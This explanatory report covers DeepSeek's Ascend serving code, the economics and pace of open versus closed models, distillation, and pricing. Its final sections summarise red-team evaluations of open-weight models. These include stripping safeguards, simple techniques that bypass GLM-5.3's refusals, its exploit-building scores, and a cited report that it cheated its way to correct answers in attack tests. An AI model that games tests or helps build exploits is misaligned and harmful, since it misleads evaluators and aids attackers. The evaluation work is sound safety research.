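According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei had software ready for DeepSeek's V4 on launch day, and DeepSeek served part of its traffic on Huawei chips from then on. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software worked immediately. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) explains that both companies benefit because DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs and Huawei lacks a leading laboratory to show that its chips work well for large models. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek published versions of DeepGEMM, DeepEP, FlashMLA and other libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips.

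DeepInfer, the engine DeepSeek published in October, already supported Huawei's Ascend chips. On 1 December DeepSeek added the production code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on these chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the code is under the Apache 2.0 licence and covers kernels, communication, memory management and scheduling. For example, the engine prepares the next batch while the chip is working on the current one, so the chip is idle less.

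DeepSeek also published operating figures for a system of 128 linked Ascend 950DT chips. Prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, and 97.2 per cent of the input came from the cache. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, after which each user received about 138 tokens per second. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) gives DeepSeek's comparison with a rival product that the company did not name:

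| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| New input tokens per second per chip | 26,030 | 77,740 |
| Output tokens per second per chip | 7,409 | 17,840 |
| Median time to first token | 277 ms | 205 ms |
| Revenue per chip-hour | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan |

赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, infers that the rival is probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepInfer's code supports that generation of Nvidia chips. The revenue figures use off-peak prices and assume that the chips are 80 per cent busy. The data cover only two hours of one afternoon, according to the technology writer 大G看科技 (2026) in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*. DeepSeek has not published its costs. On these figures, an Ascend chip gives the better return only if it costs less than 37 per cent as much to buy and run as the rival does.

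The speed gap between the chips also depends on their load. DeepSeek published charts for an Ascend 950DT and a B200 running the same engine with the same settings, and 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* estimates the values from them. With 8 requests per chip, the Ascend produced 2,700 tokens per second and the B200 2,900. With 256, they produced 9,900 and 27,600, so the Ascend fell from 93 to 36 per cent of the B200's speed. At light loads, both chips probably spend much of their time on delays that a faster chip does little to shorten.

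Few hosts could afford to run their chips at such low loads. With 64 requests, the Ascend produced about 8,400 tokens per second, or 131 per user, which is close to the 138 in DeepSeek's live service. DeepSeek may therefore run its chips near that load, where the Ascend is about 47 per cent as fast as the B200. This is an estimate, because DeepSeek has not disclosed how many requests each chip handles in production.

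### How the cache affects the Ascend figures

The 97.2 per cent cache rate has an enormous effect on the input figures. If a chip can process *r* new tokens per second and a share *h* of all input comes from the cache, the total input rate is:

$$R = \frac{r}{1-h}$$

| Input from the cache | Total input tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|
| None | 26,030 |
| 50 per cent | 52,060 |
| 90 per cent | 260,300 |
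| 97.2 per cent | 929,600 |

The first and last rows match the official figures in 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). The figures in the other rows hold if reading from the cache takes no extra time. If the cache rate fell from 97.2 to 90 per cent, the chip would handle only 28 per cent as much input.

Caching also explains much of the short wait for the first token. In an average prompt of 98,440 tokens, only about 2,760 are new, and one chip can process them in roughly a tenth of a second. Without caching, one chip would need 3.8 seconds to process the whole prompt. Several chips can share the work, but a user who submits a long document for the first time can still expect to wait longer than the median user.

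Revenue rises much less than volume because DeepSeek charges far less for cached input. 大G看科技 calculates that a chip used for prefill handles 35.7 times as many tokens at this cache rate as it would without a cache, but brings in only 1.7 times as much revenue.

DeepSeek still has not fully published its code for caching, load balancing and coordinating prefill with decode, as Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, notes in 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026). Its cache is distributed, so one machine can reuse another's work. DeepSeek can keep cached data for more than 72 hours after a user's last request, so the service doesn't have to reprocess all of a long conversation when the user returns to it days later.

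Another company that runs the published code may be able to process new tokens nearly as fast as DeepSeek does. DeepSeek says the public version is at most 5 per cent slower overall than its internal one, mainly because it lacks some hand-tuned code. To approach 929,600 tokens per second, the other company would also need its own distributed cache and requests that repeat as much earlier text as DeepSeek's do. DeepSeek's figures do not measure how well the published parts perform without the private ones.

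### Which chips a host can choose

Shared code also makes Huawei's chips usable for models from other laboratories. SGLang's documentation recommends settings for running Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on Huawei's Atlas servers, which use Ascend chips. With 8 chips and prompts of 3,500 tokens, the target is a new token every 20 milliseconds. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* guide explains how to run a compressed copy of that model on two or four Atlas servers, depending on the generation. A host can follow these instructions without writing its own attention kernels.

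Better software does not give Huawei more chips to sell, though. HardverFokusz.hu reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in November that Huawei's technology was about two years behind Nvidia's. The site also cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's AI computing capacity in 2026 is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. AMD's chips are probably a more realistic alternative for most companies outside China, and the missing kernels were the main obstacle to using them in the first weeks after V4's release.

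### Separating code from chips and model design

The clearest evidence about the effect of code comes from tests that keep the chip and model the same, as with the B200. In a smaller example, vLLM's developers combined many of the kernels used in each layer of DeepSeek-V3.2. This raised speed from 85.8 to 109.3 tokens per second (27 per cent) on four GB200 chips serving one request at a time. Most of the time had gone on starting kernels rather than running them, so the same change would help less with large batches. The developers later reused part of this work for V4.

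Other gains depend on the hardware. In SemiAnalysis' tests soon after V4-Pro's launch, Nvidia's GB200 system achieved up to five times the throughput of the B200. The GB200 system links 72 chips through one fast network, so tokens can move between experts without crossing the slower connections between ordinary servers. But the GB200 setup also ran prefill and decode on separate machines, which the B200 setup did not, so the gain can't be attributed to the chips alone.

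Some savings come from the model's architecture rather than from the serving code. V4's compressed attention, for example, makes the cache about 50 times smaller for a text of a million tokens, according to SemiAnalysis. A host that switches from an older model to V4 and updates its engine at the same time cannot tell from the total gain how much each change contributed.

DeepSeek's own figures from 2025 and 2026 are especially easy to misread. The Ascend system's 929,600 input tokens per second per chip is about 100 times the per-chip rate implied by the 73,700 per node that DeepSeek reported for V3. Most of the difference comes from caching, which supplied about 56 per cent of the input tokens in the earlier figure and 97.2 per cent in the later one. Counting only new tokens reduces the ratio to 6.5. The later figure is also for fully loaded chips, while the earlier one is for live traffic,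 and the ratio falls to 3.3 when DeepSeek's controlled test of V3 is used instead.

Most of the remaining gain may come from the model itself, since V4.1-Flash probably needs much less computation per token than V3. A faster chip is unlikely to explain it, because DeepSeek ran V3 on Nvidia's H800, which on paper has more than twice the Ascend's computing speed in 8-bit formats. Measuring the new code's contribution would require running the same model on the same chips with both the old code and the new.

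## Effects on rival laboratories, hosting companies and prices

Faster serving code saves the most money for the companies that serve the most tokens, which are rarely small laboratories with open models. A published method can therefore help a laboratory without helping it catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI development as a whole. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and they would have to make up for that difference through efficiency to catch up.

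### Competing with a tenth of the compute

A laboratory with little compute can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models. To catch up, it has to gain more from this than the leaders do. If *C* is the compute of a large laboratory *L* or a small one *S*, and *e* is how much progress each gets from a unit of compute, the gap between them is:

$$R = \frac{C_L}{C_S} \times \frac{e_L}{e_S}$$

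If a large laboratory has ten times the compute of a small one and both are equally efficient, it has ten times the effective compute. A method that doubles the efficiency of both does not change this ratio. The ratio falls to 5 only if the small laboratory alone has the method.

Epoch AI doubts that small laboratories can invent faster than large ones. Scarce compute pushes small laboratories to look for savings, such as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention. But testing ideas also takes compute, and laboratories use most of theirs for experiments. Large laboratories can pay researchers more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

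Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern transformer-based language models and reasoning models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only the most famous inventions. DeepSeek and Moonshot invented several of the attention methods that open laboratories now share, and outsiders cannot count the inventions that closed laboratories have kept secret.

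Laboratories can copy AI techniques even from sparse descriptions. A small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design came close to reproducing the system, which Google DeepMind built to predict protein shapes, within seven months. The team's version scored 80.3 on an accuracy measure, compared with 90.2 for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the training compute. But a laboratory that copies a method must still train a new model, which may take three months, and the leading laboratories keep advancing in the meantime.

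Epoch AI also points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not freed them from doing compute-heavy research. This comparison doesn't measure how much more compute they would have needed without published methods. Z.ai added sparse attention to GLM-5 with about a fiftieth as many training tokens as DeepSeek used, which suggests that copying a single method can save a lot of compute.

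### Who gains from a published method

Closed laboratories can read every open release and publish nothing in return. Suppose five open laboratories each invent a method that cuts the compute they need by 20 per cent, and the methods can be combined. An open laboratory using only its own method would become 1.25 times as efficient. If all five publish, each becomes 3.05 times as efficient. A closed laboratory with one equally effective secret method can use all six and becomes 3.81 times as efficient. The open laboratories gain much more by publishing than by working alone, but a closed laboratory's tenfold lead over them would still grow to 12.5-fold.

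The result reverses if the closed laboratory already had the five methods, because it then gains nothing from the releases while the open laboratories gain a great deal. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

Small laboratories might share even if sharing also helps the leaders, because their realistic alternative is to work alone with little compute. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, describes many Chinese laboratories building on each other's work, and considers this a great advantage over Silicon Valley, where engineers pass on secrets informally to friends after work. Sharing improves the small laboratories' position most against other small laboratories that do not take part. A closed company may still save the most money, since the same percentage saving is worth more on a larger bill.

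### What DeepSeek-R1 passed on to smaller models

Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising of the three options, because a laboratory that is behind has stronger models to learn from. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. The models in the table all started from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

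| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model keeps 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 per cent on AIME. On GPQA, the relative loss is larger than it appears from the raw scores, because each question has four options and guessing alone would score 25 per cent. R1 scores 46.5 points above that level, the 7-billion-parameter model 24.1 and the smallest only 8.8. A laboratory that reported only MATH could make it look as if distillation loses almost no performance.

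The largest distilled model fits on far fewer chips than R1, which has 671 billion parameters in total, about 21 times as many. The column of active parameters doesn't show this benefit. The distilled model doesn't save much computation per token, since it uses all 32 billion of its parameters for each one. The table also can't show how much of each score came from R1, because the Qwen models could already solve some of these problems.

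Across a wider range of tests, Epoch AI estimates that distillation makes a laboratory several times more compute-efficient, but probably not ten times, though it acknowledges that the evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, a fully open American model, matched or beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of the method. If distillation makes a small laboratory three times as efficient and does nothing for the leader, a tenfold gap between them shrinks to 3.3-fold.

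Lambert expects distillation to matter less as laboratories rely more on reinforcement learning. A student model can imitate a teacher model's successful answers, but it also needs training on its own mistakes. The laboratory developing the student must therefore build the reinforcement learning environments and pay for this training itself.

### Distilling from open weights and from a closed service

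A customer of a closed service normally receives only text. Someone who has the weights can also see the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token. The two kinds of training minimise different errors at each position:

$$L_{text} = -\log p_S(x), \qquad L_{full} = -\sum_{v} p_T(v) \log p_S(v)$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, $x$ is the token the teacher wrote, and the sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If the teacher wrote "large", a student trained on full probabilities learns not only that word but also that "big" was nearly as likely and "purple" was not. Training on full probabilities is easiest when both models divide text into the same tokens.

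Strictly, distillation means training on a model's full probabilities, though most people also use the word for training on its written examples. Epoch AI is inconsistent about which method DeepSeek used for the Qwen models, mentioning full probabilities in one note and describing the 800,000 written examples in another. Written examples are enough to produce results like those in the table, so the extra information in open weights is useful but not essential.

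Control is the bigger difference between open weights and a closed service. Nobody can cut off a laboratory that has downloaded R1, limit how many answers it generates or replace its model with a weaker one. The developer of a closed service can close accounts and reserve its best model for itself or for chosen customers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, perhaps 100 billion tokens. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, that would cost $1 million, so the price does little to deter a well-funded rival.

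### How far open models are behind

Estimates of the gap depend heavily on the method. In a later analysis, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better on an index of many benchmarks. It counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of resampled results. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and looked for the first closed model on public sale that scored at least as high as the open one.

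Dborin (2026) repeated such a calculation for 18 measures in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open AI, used data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete.

| Source | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert | February 2026 | About 6 months |
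| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 with a stricter rule |
| Dborin | June 2026 | Just under 5 months, averaged over 18 measures |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |

Epoch AI's own figure for the lag rises from four months to six if the open model must score strictly higher than the model it is compared with, rather than get a score that is statistically hard to tell apart. The lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka's lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it reached 93 by 3 December because 29 days had passed without a better open model. A figure from the day of a big release will nearly always be lower than an average over several months.

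The choice of tests can change the trend. Dborin fitted a line to the gap on one headline index and found that the gap would reach zero around 3 December 2026. He did not believe this projection, because the average over the 18 measures was almost flat. On that day Raschka found a gap of three months, though on a different index from the same company. Raschka's lags for earlier release days also show no steady decline: 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

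Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, do find a narrowing gap. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. That time has halved with each era. Their measure doesn't show how far open models trail the best closed models, which have usually improved by the time an open model matches the first one. Three eras are also very few points to establish a trend.

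Most of these figures probably understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed laboratories do not release all their best models. The gap also varies by skill. For example, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in hacking higher than most of the general estimates.

### Why a steady gap does not show what caused it

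It is tempting to conclude that open release keeps the smaller laboratories in the race. But a steady gap would also appear if nobody shared anything and every laboratory's compute grew at the same rate. Suppose that capability depends only on compute multiplied by efficiency, and that the leaders' total grows by a factor of *g* each year. A laboratory that is behind by a factor of *R* then has a lag in years of:

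$$\text{lag} = \frac{\log R}{\log g}$$

If *g* is 10, a laboratory behind by a factor of 10 is a year behind, and one behind by a factor of 3.3 is about six months behind. Both lags stay the same as long as *R* does. Epoch AI suspects that the gap in capabilities has changed little because the gap in compute has changed little.

The steady gap between open and closed laboratories doesn't rule out a large effect of open release. If published methods speed up both equally, the gap stays the same. Isolating the effect would require knowing how quickly DeepSeek or Moonshot would have progressed without the other's releases. Both also had papers, new chips, experienced researchers and the answers of closed models to draw on.

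The measure also depends on which companies choose to publish. If OpenAI released the weights of its best model, the gap would almost disappear, although no other laboratory would have learned anything yet. The gap would grow if Moonshot kept its next model closed, even though Moonshot had not become less skilled.

### How investors reacted to open and closed releases

Bond yields, the annual returns that buyers of bonds demand, indirectly reflect what investors expect from open models. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) examined 23 open and 24 closed model releases between late 2022 and August 2025. For each, he followed US bond yields from 15 trading days before the release to 15 days after it. Many of these periods overlap, so he estimated the daily changes around open and closed releases together, relative to the general trend.

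Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones, a difference of a little under 0.3 percentage points. The fall and the difference between the two groups are statistically strong. The rise is less certain, and in some checks it is indistinguishable from the trend.

Open models are also usually weaker than closed ones and more often Chinese, but Björkegren found that neither the models' test scores nor their developers' nationality explained the pattern. He assumes that companies do not time releases around other economic news, and with 47 events, a few coincidences could affect the result.

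Even if open releases did move bond yields, it is unclear why. Investors might expect more companies to borrow to build their own AI systems, or they might expect faster growth or greater danger. The results provide little evidence about whether open models hurt closed laboratories. Share prices of large US technology companies may have done worse around open releases in 2023 and 2024, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this.

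Share-price falls after single events are harder to interpret. Nvidia's shares fell sharply on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. Technology shares fell again after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Moonshot did not publish K3's weights until 27 July, a week after that report. Investors knew the weights were coming, but may have reacted mainly to the news that a Chinese company could train such a strong model.

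### Who uses open models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 open language models by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion and American ones for 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen alone had 942 million. In February, 69 per cent of new models built on open ones were based on Qwen.

Download counts measure interest better than they measure use. Automated tests download the same small model repeatedly, while a hosting company may download a large model once and serve it to millions of people. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far from the strongest.

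Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open models' share of the tokens processed through the routing service OpenRouter rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then fell back to 25 per cent by December. They attribute the fall to popular closed models from Elon Musk's xAI. By August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter were open, by Mozilla's count.

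OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and young companies. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that it handles just under 1 per cent of the market, and many large customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But open models are also popular elsewhere. Cloutier and colleagues report that the host Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026.

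In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, with half using both. But developers put open models into finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Their most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure, followed by security, maintenance and the difficulty of deployment. Weak performance was near the bottom of the list. A company that wants to use an open model without these problems can pay a host to run it.

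Composer 2, which Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, shows how a company can use open weights to compete. Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell programming tools. Without open weights, Cursor would have had to train a large model from scratch or rely on these rivals for one. Because K2.5 already had general abilities, Cursor could concentrate on programming. Moonshot lost some control over its model but gained a commercial partner, and Fireworks gained a customer.

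### What hosts charge

Anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open model, and many companies have started to. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025. Fourteen open models each had at least ten hosts, while a closed model usually had one or two.

Open models cost about 87 to 90 per cent less than closed models with the same score on Artificial Analysis' index. The lower figure comes from a regression in which being open reduces the logarithm of the price by 2 ($1 - e^{-2}$ is about 0.87). Competition between hosts is probably one reason, since prices of open models changed in 5.5 per cent of weeks, compared with 1.8 per cent for closed ones. Customers may also pay more for closed models because these have abilities that the index doesn't measure, or because customers trust the supplier more.

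The discount is smaller for the strongest open models. Mozilla found that in August 2026 the best one cost 30 per cent as much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and scored two points lower. DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 that month, which Mozilla calls the first increase in an open model's list price. Other hosts could still offer the same model at the old price if their own costs allowed it, an option that customers of a closed model don't have.

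Prices for the same model can vary widely between hosts. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, sent the same tasks to competing hosts of six open models. The largest difference was for Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model. Its most expensive host charged about 22 cents per million tokens, 8.8 times the 2.5 cents charged by the cheapest. The ratio was 2.3 for a DeepSeek model and 1.5 for one from Mistral. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) likewise reports that hosts' prices for popular models are close together.

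One study of hosting companies found that higher prices went with shorter waiting times (a correlation of −0.61) but had almost no correlation with accuracy. In 5 of 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host trailed the most accurate one by more than five percentage points. A customer who tested the hosts and chose the cheapest one with good accuracy typically paid half as much as with the most expensive host. The cheaper host was often slow, however, so this approach suits overnight work better than live chat.

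When a host cuts its prices, customers get most of the benefit unless the host's costs fall too. Demirer and colleagues' preliminary estimates suggest that a host that cuts its price by 10 per cent sells slightly more than 10 per cent more tokens in the short run. Its revenue therefore barely changes, but it needs more chips to serve the extra requests.

Closed laboratories face pressure mainly from customers whose needs an open model can nearly meet. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, predicts that customers who value AI least will switch to the cheap open model and those who value it most will stay, so a closed company should cut prices for the customers in between. Demirer and colleagues found that closed developers rarely changed the price of an existing model. Developers could achieve much the same effect by selling a smaller, cheaper model, as OpenAI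 does with GPT-5 mini.

### Why companies release their models

A company that publishes its weights gives up some sales, so it needs to benefit in another way. Nvidia benefits because it sells chips, which other companies need to run its open Nemotron models. Amazon can earn money from customers who run Ergo on its cloud computing service, even if it charges nothing for the model.

Reputation matters more to laboratories that few customers know. After DeepSeek's success with R1, the Chinese search company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and released ERNIE 4.5 openly, citing DeepSeek as a reason. Openness may also attract researchers who want others to read and use their work. This would help DeepSeek, which pays much less than its American rivals, but the effect is hard to measure.

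Limited compute gives Chinese laboratories a further reason to release their model weights. A company that can't buy enough chips to serve everyone loses less by letting others host its model, and it benefits when outside engineers make the model cheaper to run. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of this around major US policy events such as new export controls on chips. They counted forks, which are copies developers make of a code project to change it. Weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for Chinese language-model projects and by 0.012 for American ones.

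The timing fits the argument but does not prove it, because China's government had encouraged open-source software long before the controls and interest in language models was growing quickly anyway. The study also measures what developers did with code, which may have little to do with why Moonshot or DeepSeek published weights.

### Moonshot's revenue shares and Alibaba's closed models

Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3 shows a benefit and a drawback of letting others host a model. LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* reports that demand after the launch was so high that Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers and kept its compute for existing ones. Other hosts could serve the people it turned away, but under a plain MIT licence Moonshot would have earned nothing from this, and it needs money for its next models. Its annual recurring revenue was $300 million in June 2026,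 while Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion in August.

K3's licence requires large hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot, which gives the company a way to collect money from them. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) says that Moonshot was discussing revenue shares with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A Tencent Technology headline listed with LatePost's article put Moonshot's demand at 30 per cent. At that share, a host that needs $2.10 per million tokens to cover its costs would have to charge $3. Moonshot would earn income from such agreements without using its own chips, but they would remove part of the price advantage that makes open models attractive.

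Moonshot's president said on 18 July that the company's sales to businesses had grown several-fold since it announced K3, with the largest one-day increase in its history. Nobody could download the weights until nine days later. A strong model evidently brought in customers by itself, although some may have chosen K3 because they expected to be able to run it elsewhere later.

Other companies have kept their best models closed once they could sell them. OpenAI published its first language model in full but sold only access to GPT-3 and its main successors. It cited safety, but critics noted that the change came when the models became commercially useful. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in a July 2024 essay, yet in April 2026 Meta offered its Muse Spark model only as a service.

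According to Epoch AI, Alibaba had published most of its Qwen models but kept the best ones closed since mid-2024. The open models bring it many users. Lambert and Brand found that people downloaded six small Qwen3 models 32.9 million times in February 2026, about as often as all the models from six rival laboratories combined. Alibaba can then sell its strongest models, and the computing power to run them, through its own cloud.

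This works only while the closed models are clearly better than rivals' open ones. In April 2026 Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's index, while Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. The difference is well within the margin of error, so customers had little reason to pay extra for the closed model's general ability. In August Alibaba released the weights of Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to another headline on LatePost's page. Alibaba is also an investor in Moonshot, so it can profit from both its rival's open model and its own.

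## Effects on safety: misuse, scrutiny and the pace of development

A company that publishes its weights gives up most of its ways to stop people from misusing the model. Developers train a closed model to refuse dangerous requests. They also control the service, so they can block suspicious requests and close the accounts of people who abuse it. Only the training goes out with the weights, and people who have the weights can remove its effects. The developer can't see who does this, and it can't withdraw the model or make anybody install a safer version.

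Removing safeguards takes some skill, but Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can alter a model once and share the result for ordinary users to download and run. They also describe a kind of misuse that needs no dangerous knowledge. A closed service can add hidden marks to show that AI produced a text or image, but someone running their own copy of a model can leave the marks out, which makes fake material harder to trace.

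### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. Its researchers trained one version to be as capable as possible at weapons-related biological tasks and another to be as capable as possible at hacking, then compared both with existing open and closed models. An ordinary safety test would have revealed less, because it measures a model with its safeguards in place, and an attacker has no reason to keep them.

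*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological know-how and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not advance them substantially, and it published the weights.

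The comparison with other open models supports OpenAI's decision to release the weights, since someone with bad intentions could already have downloaded DeepSeek's or Moonshot's. The comparison is less reassuring about the overall risk, because all these models scored close to experts. However, a model that answers questions well may still not enable a beginner to do the laboratory work. The result also depends on how hard OpenAI tried to make its model more capable, and a group with better training data might produce a more capable version.

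### GLM-5.3 and hacking

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a harder case because earlier open models were much weaker at some of the same tasks. After announcing the model, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to do safety work (Axios, 2026), then published them in late August 2026. A month later, Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April but offered it only to selected defenders, because the model could build complex exploits without help. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make the program do what an attacker wants.

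Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the scores:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Build a complete exploit for a known flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Take full control of an open-source program (100 tasks) | 4 per cent | 6 per cent |

The differences between the two models are small enough to be due to chance. On the first test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 12.2 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 13.7 per cent. With 410 attempts each, chance alone would often produce a larger gap. An attacker can also try more than once. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would give GLM-5.3 a 93 per cent chance of at least one success. But some flaws are much harder to exploit than others, and repeated attempts at a hard one would help less.

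GLM-5.2 (the predecessor of GLM-5.3) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on the second test. Anthropic takes this as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold, but the scores alone are weak evidence for that. If each model tried every task once, GLM-5.3 solved four tasks that GLM-5.2 did not. Even if the two models were equally good, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that GLM-5.3 came out ahead on all four tasks where their results differed.

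The study's browser test is more persuasive. A researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a local copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and built a web page that combined them to read files on a visitor's computer.

Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. But the non-profit SaferAI found similarly weak safeguards in GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks that could help attackers.

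The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that required many steps, with later steps depending on earlier ones. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once. In those three, it used one compromised application to reach other machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model, although the company had seen the same progression in closed models since GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

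All of these results come from test environments. They show that GLM-5.3 can carry out parts of an attack, but not how many criminals use it or how much damage they do.

### How far open models trail in hacking

Open models trail closed ones by some months. If defenders get a strong closed model first, they can use this delay to find and fix flaws before anybody can download a model of similar ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both estimated the length of the delay.

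In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described two kinds of test. The first had 70 separate tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might manage to those that need ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack took 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take an expert about 20 hours. The network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attacks on well-defended companies would be harder.

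CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used its own tests. In October, Barry used Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, to estimate the gap for the newer GLM-5.3.

| Evaluator | Open model | Similar closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, separate tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
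| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | The leading closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |

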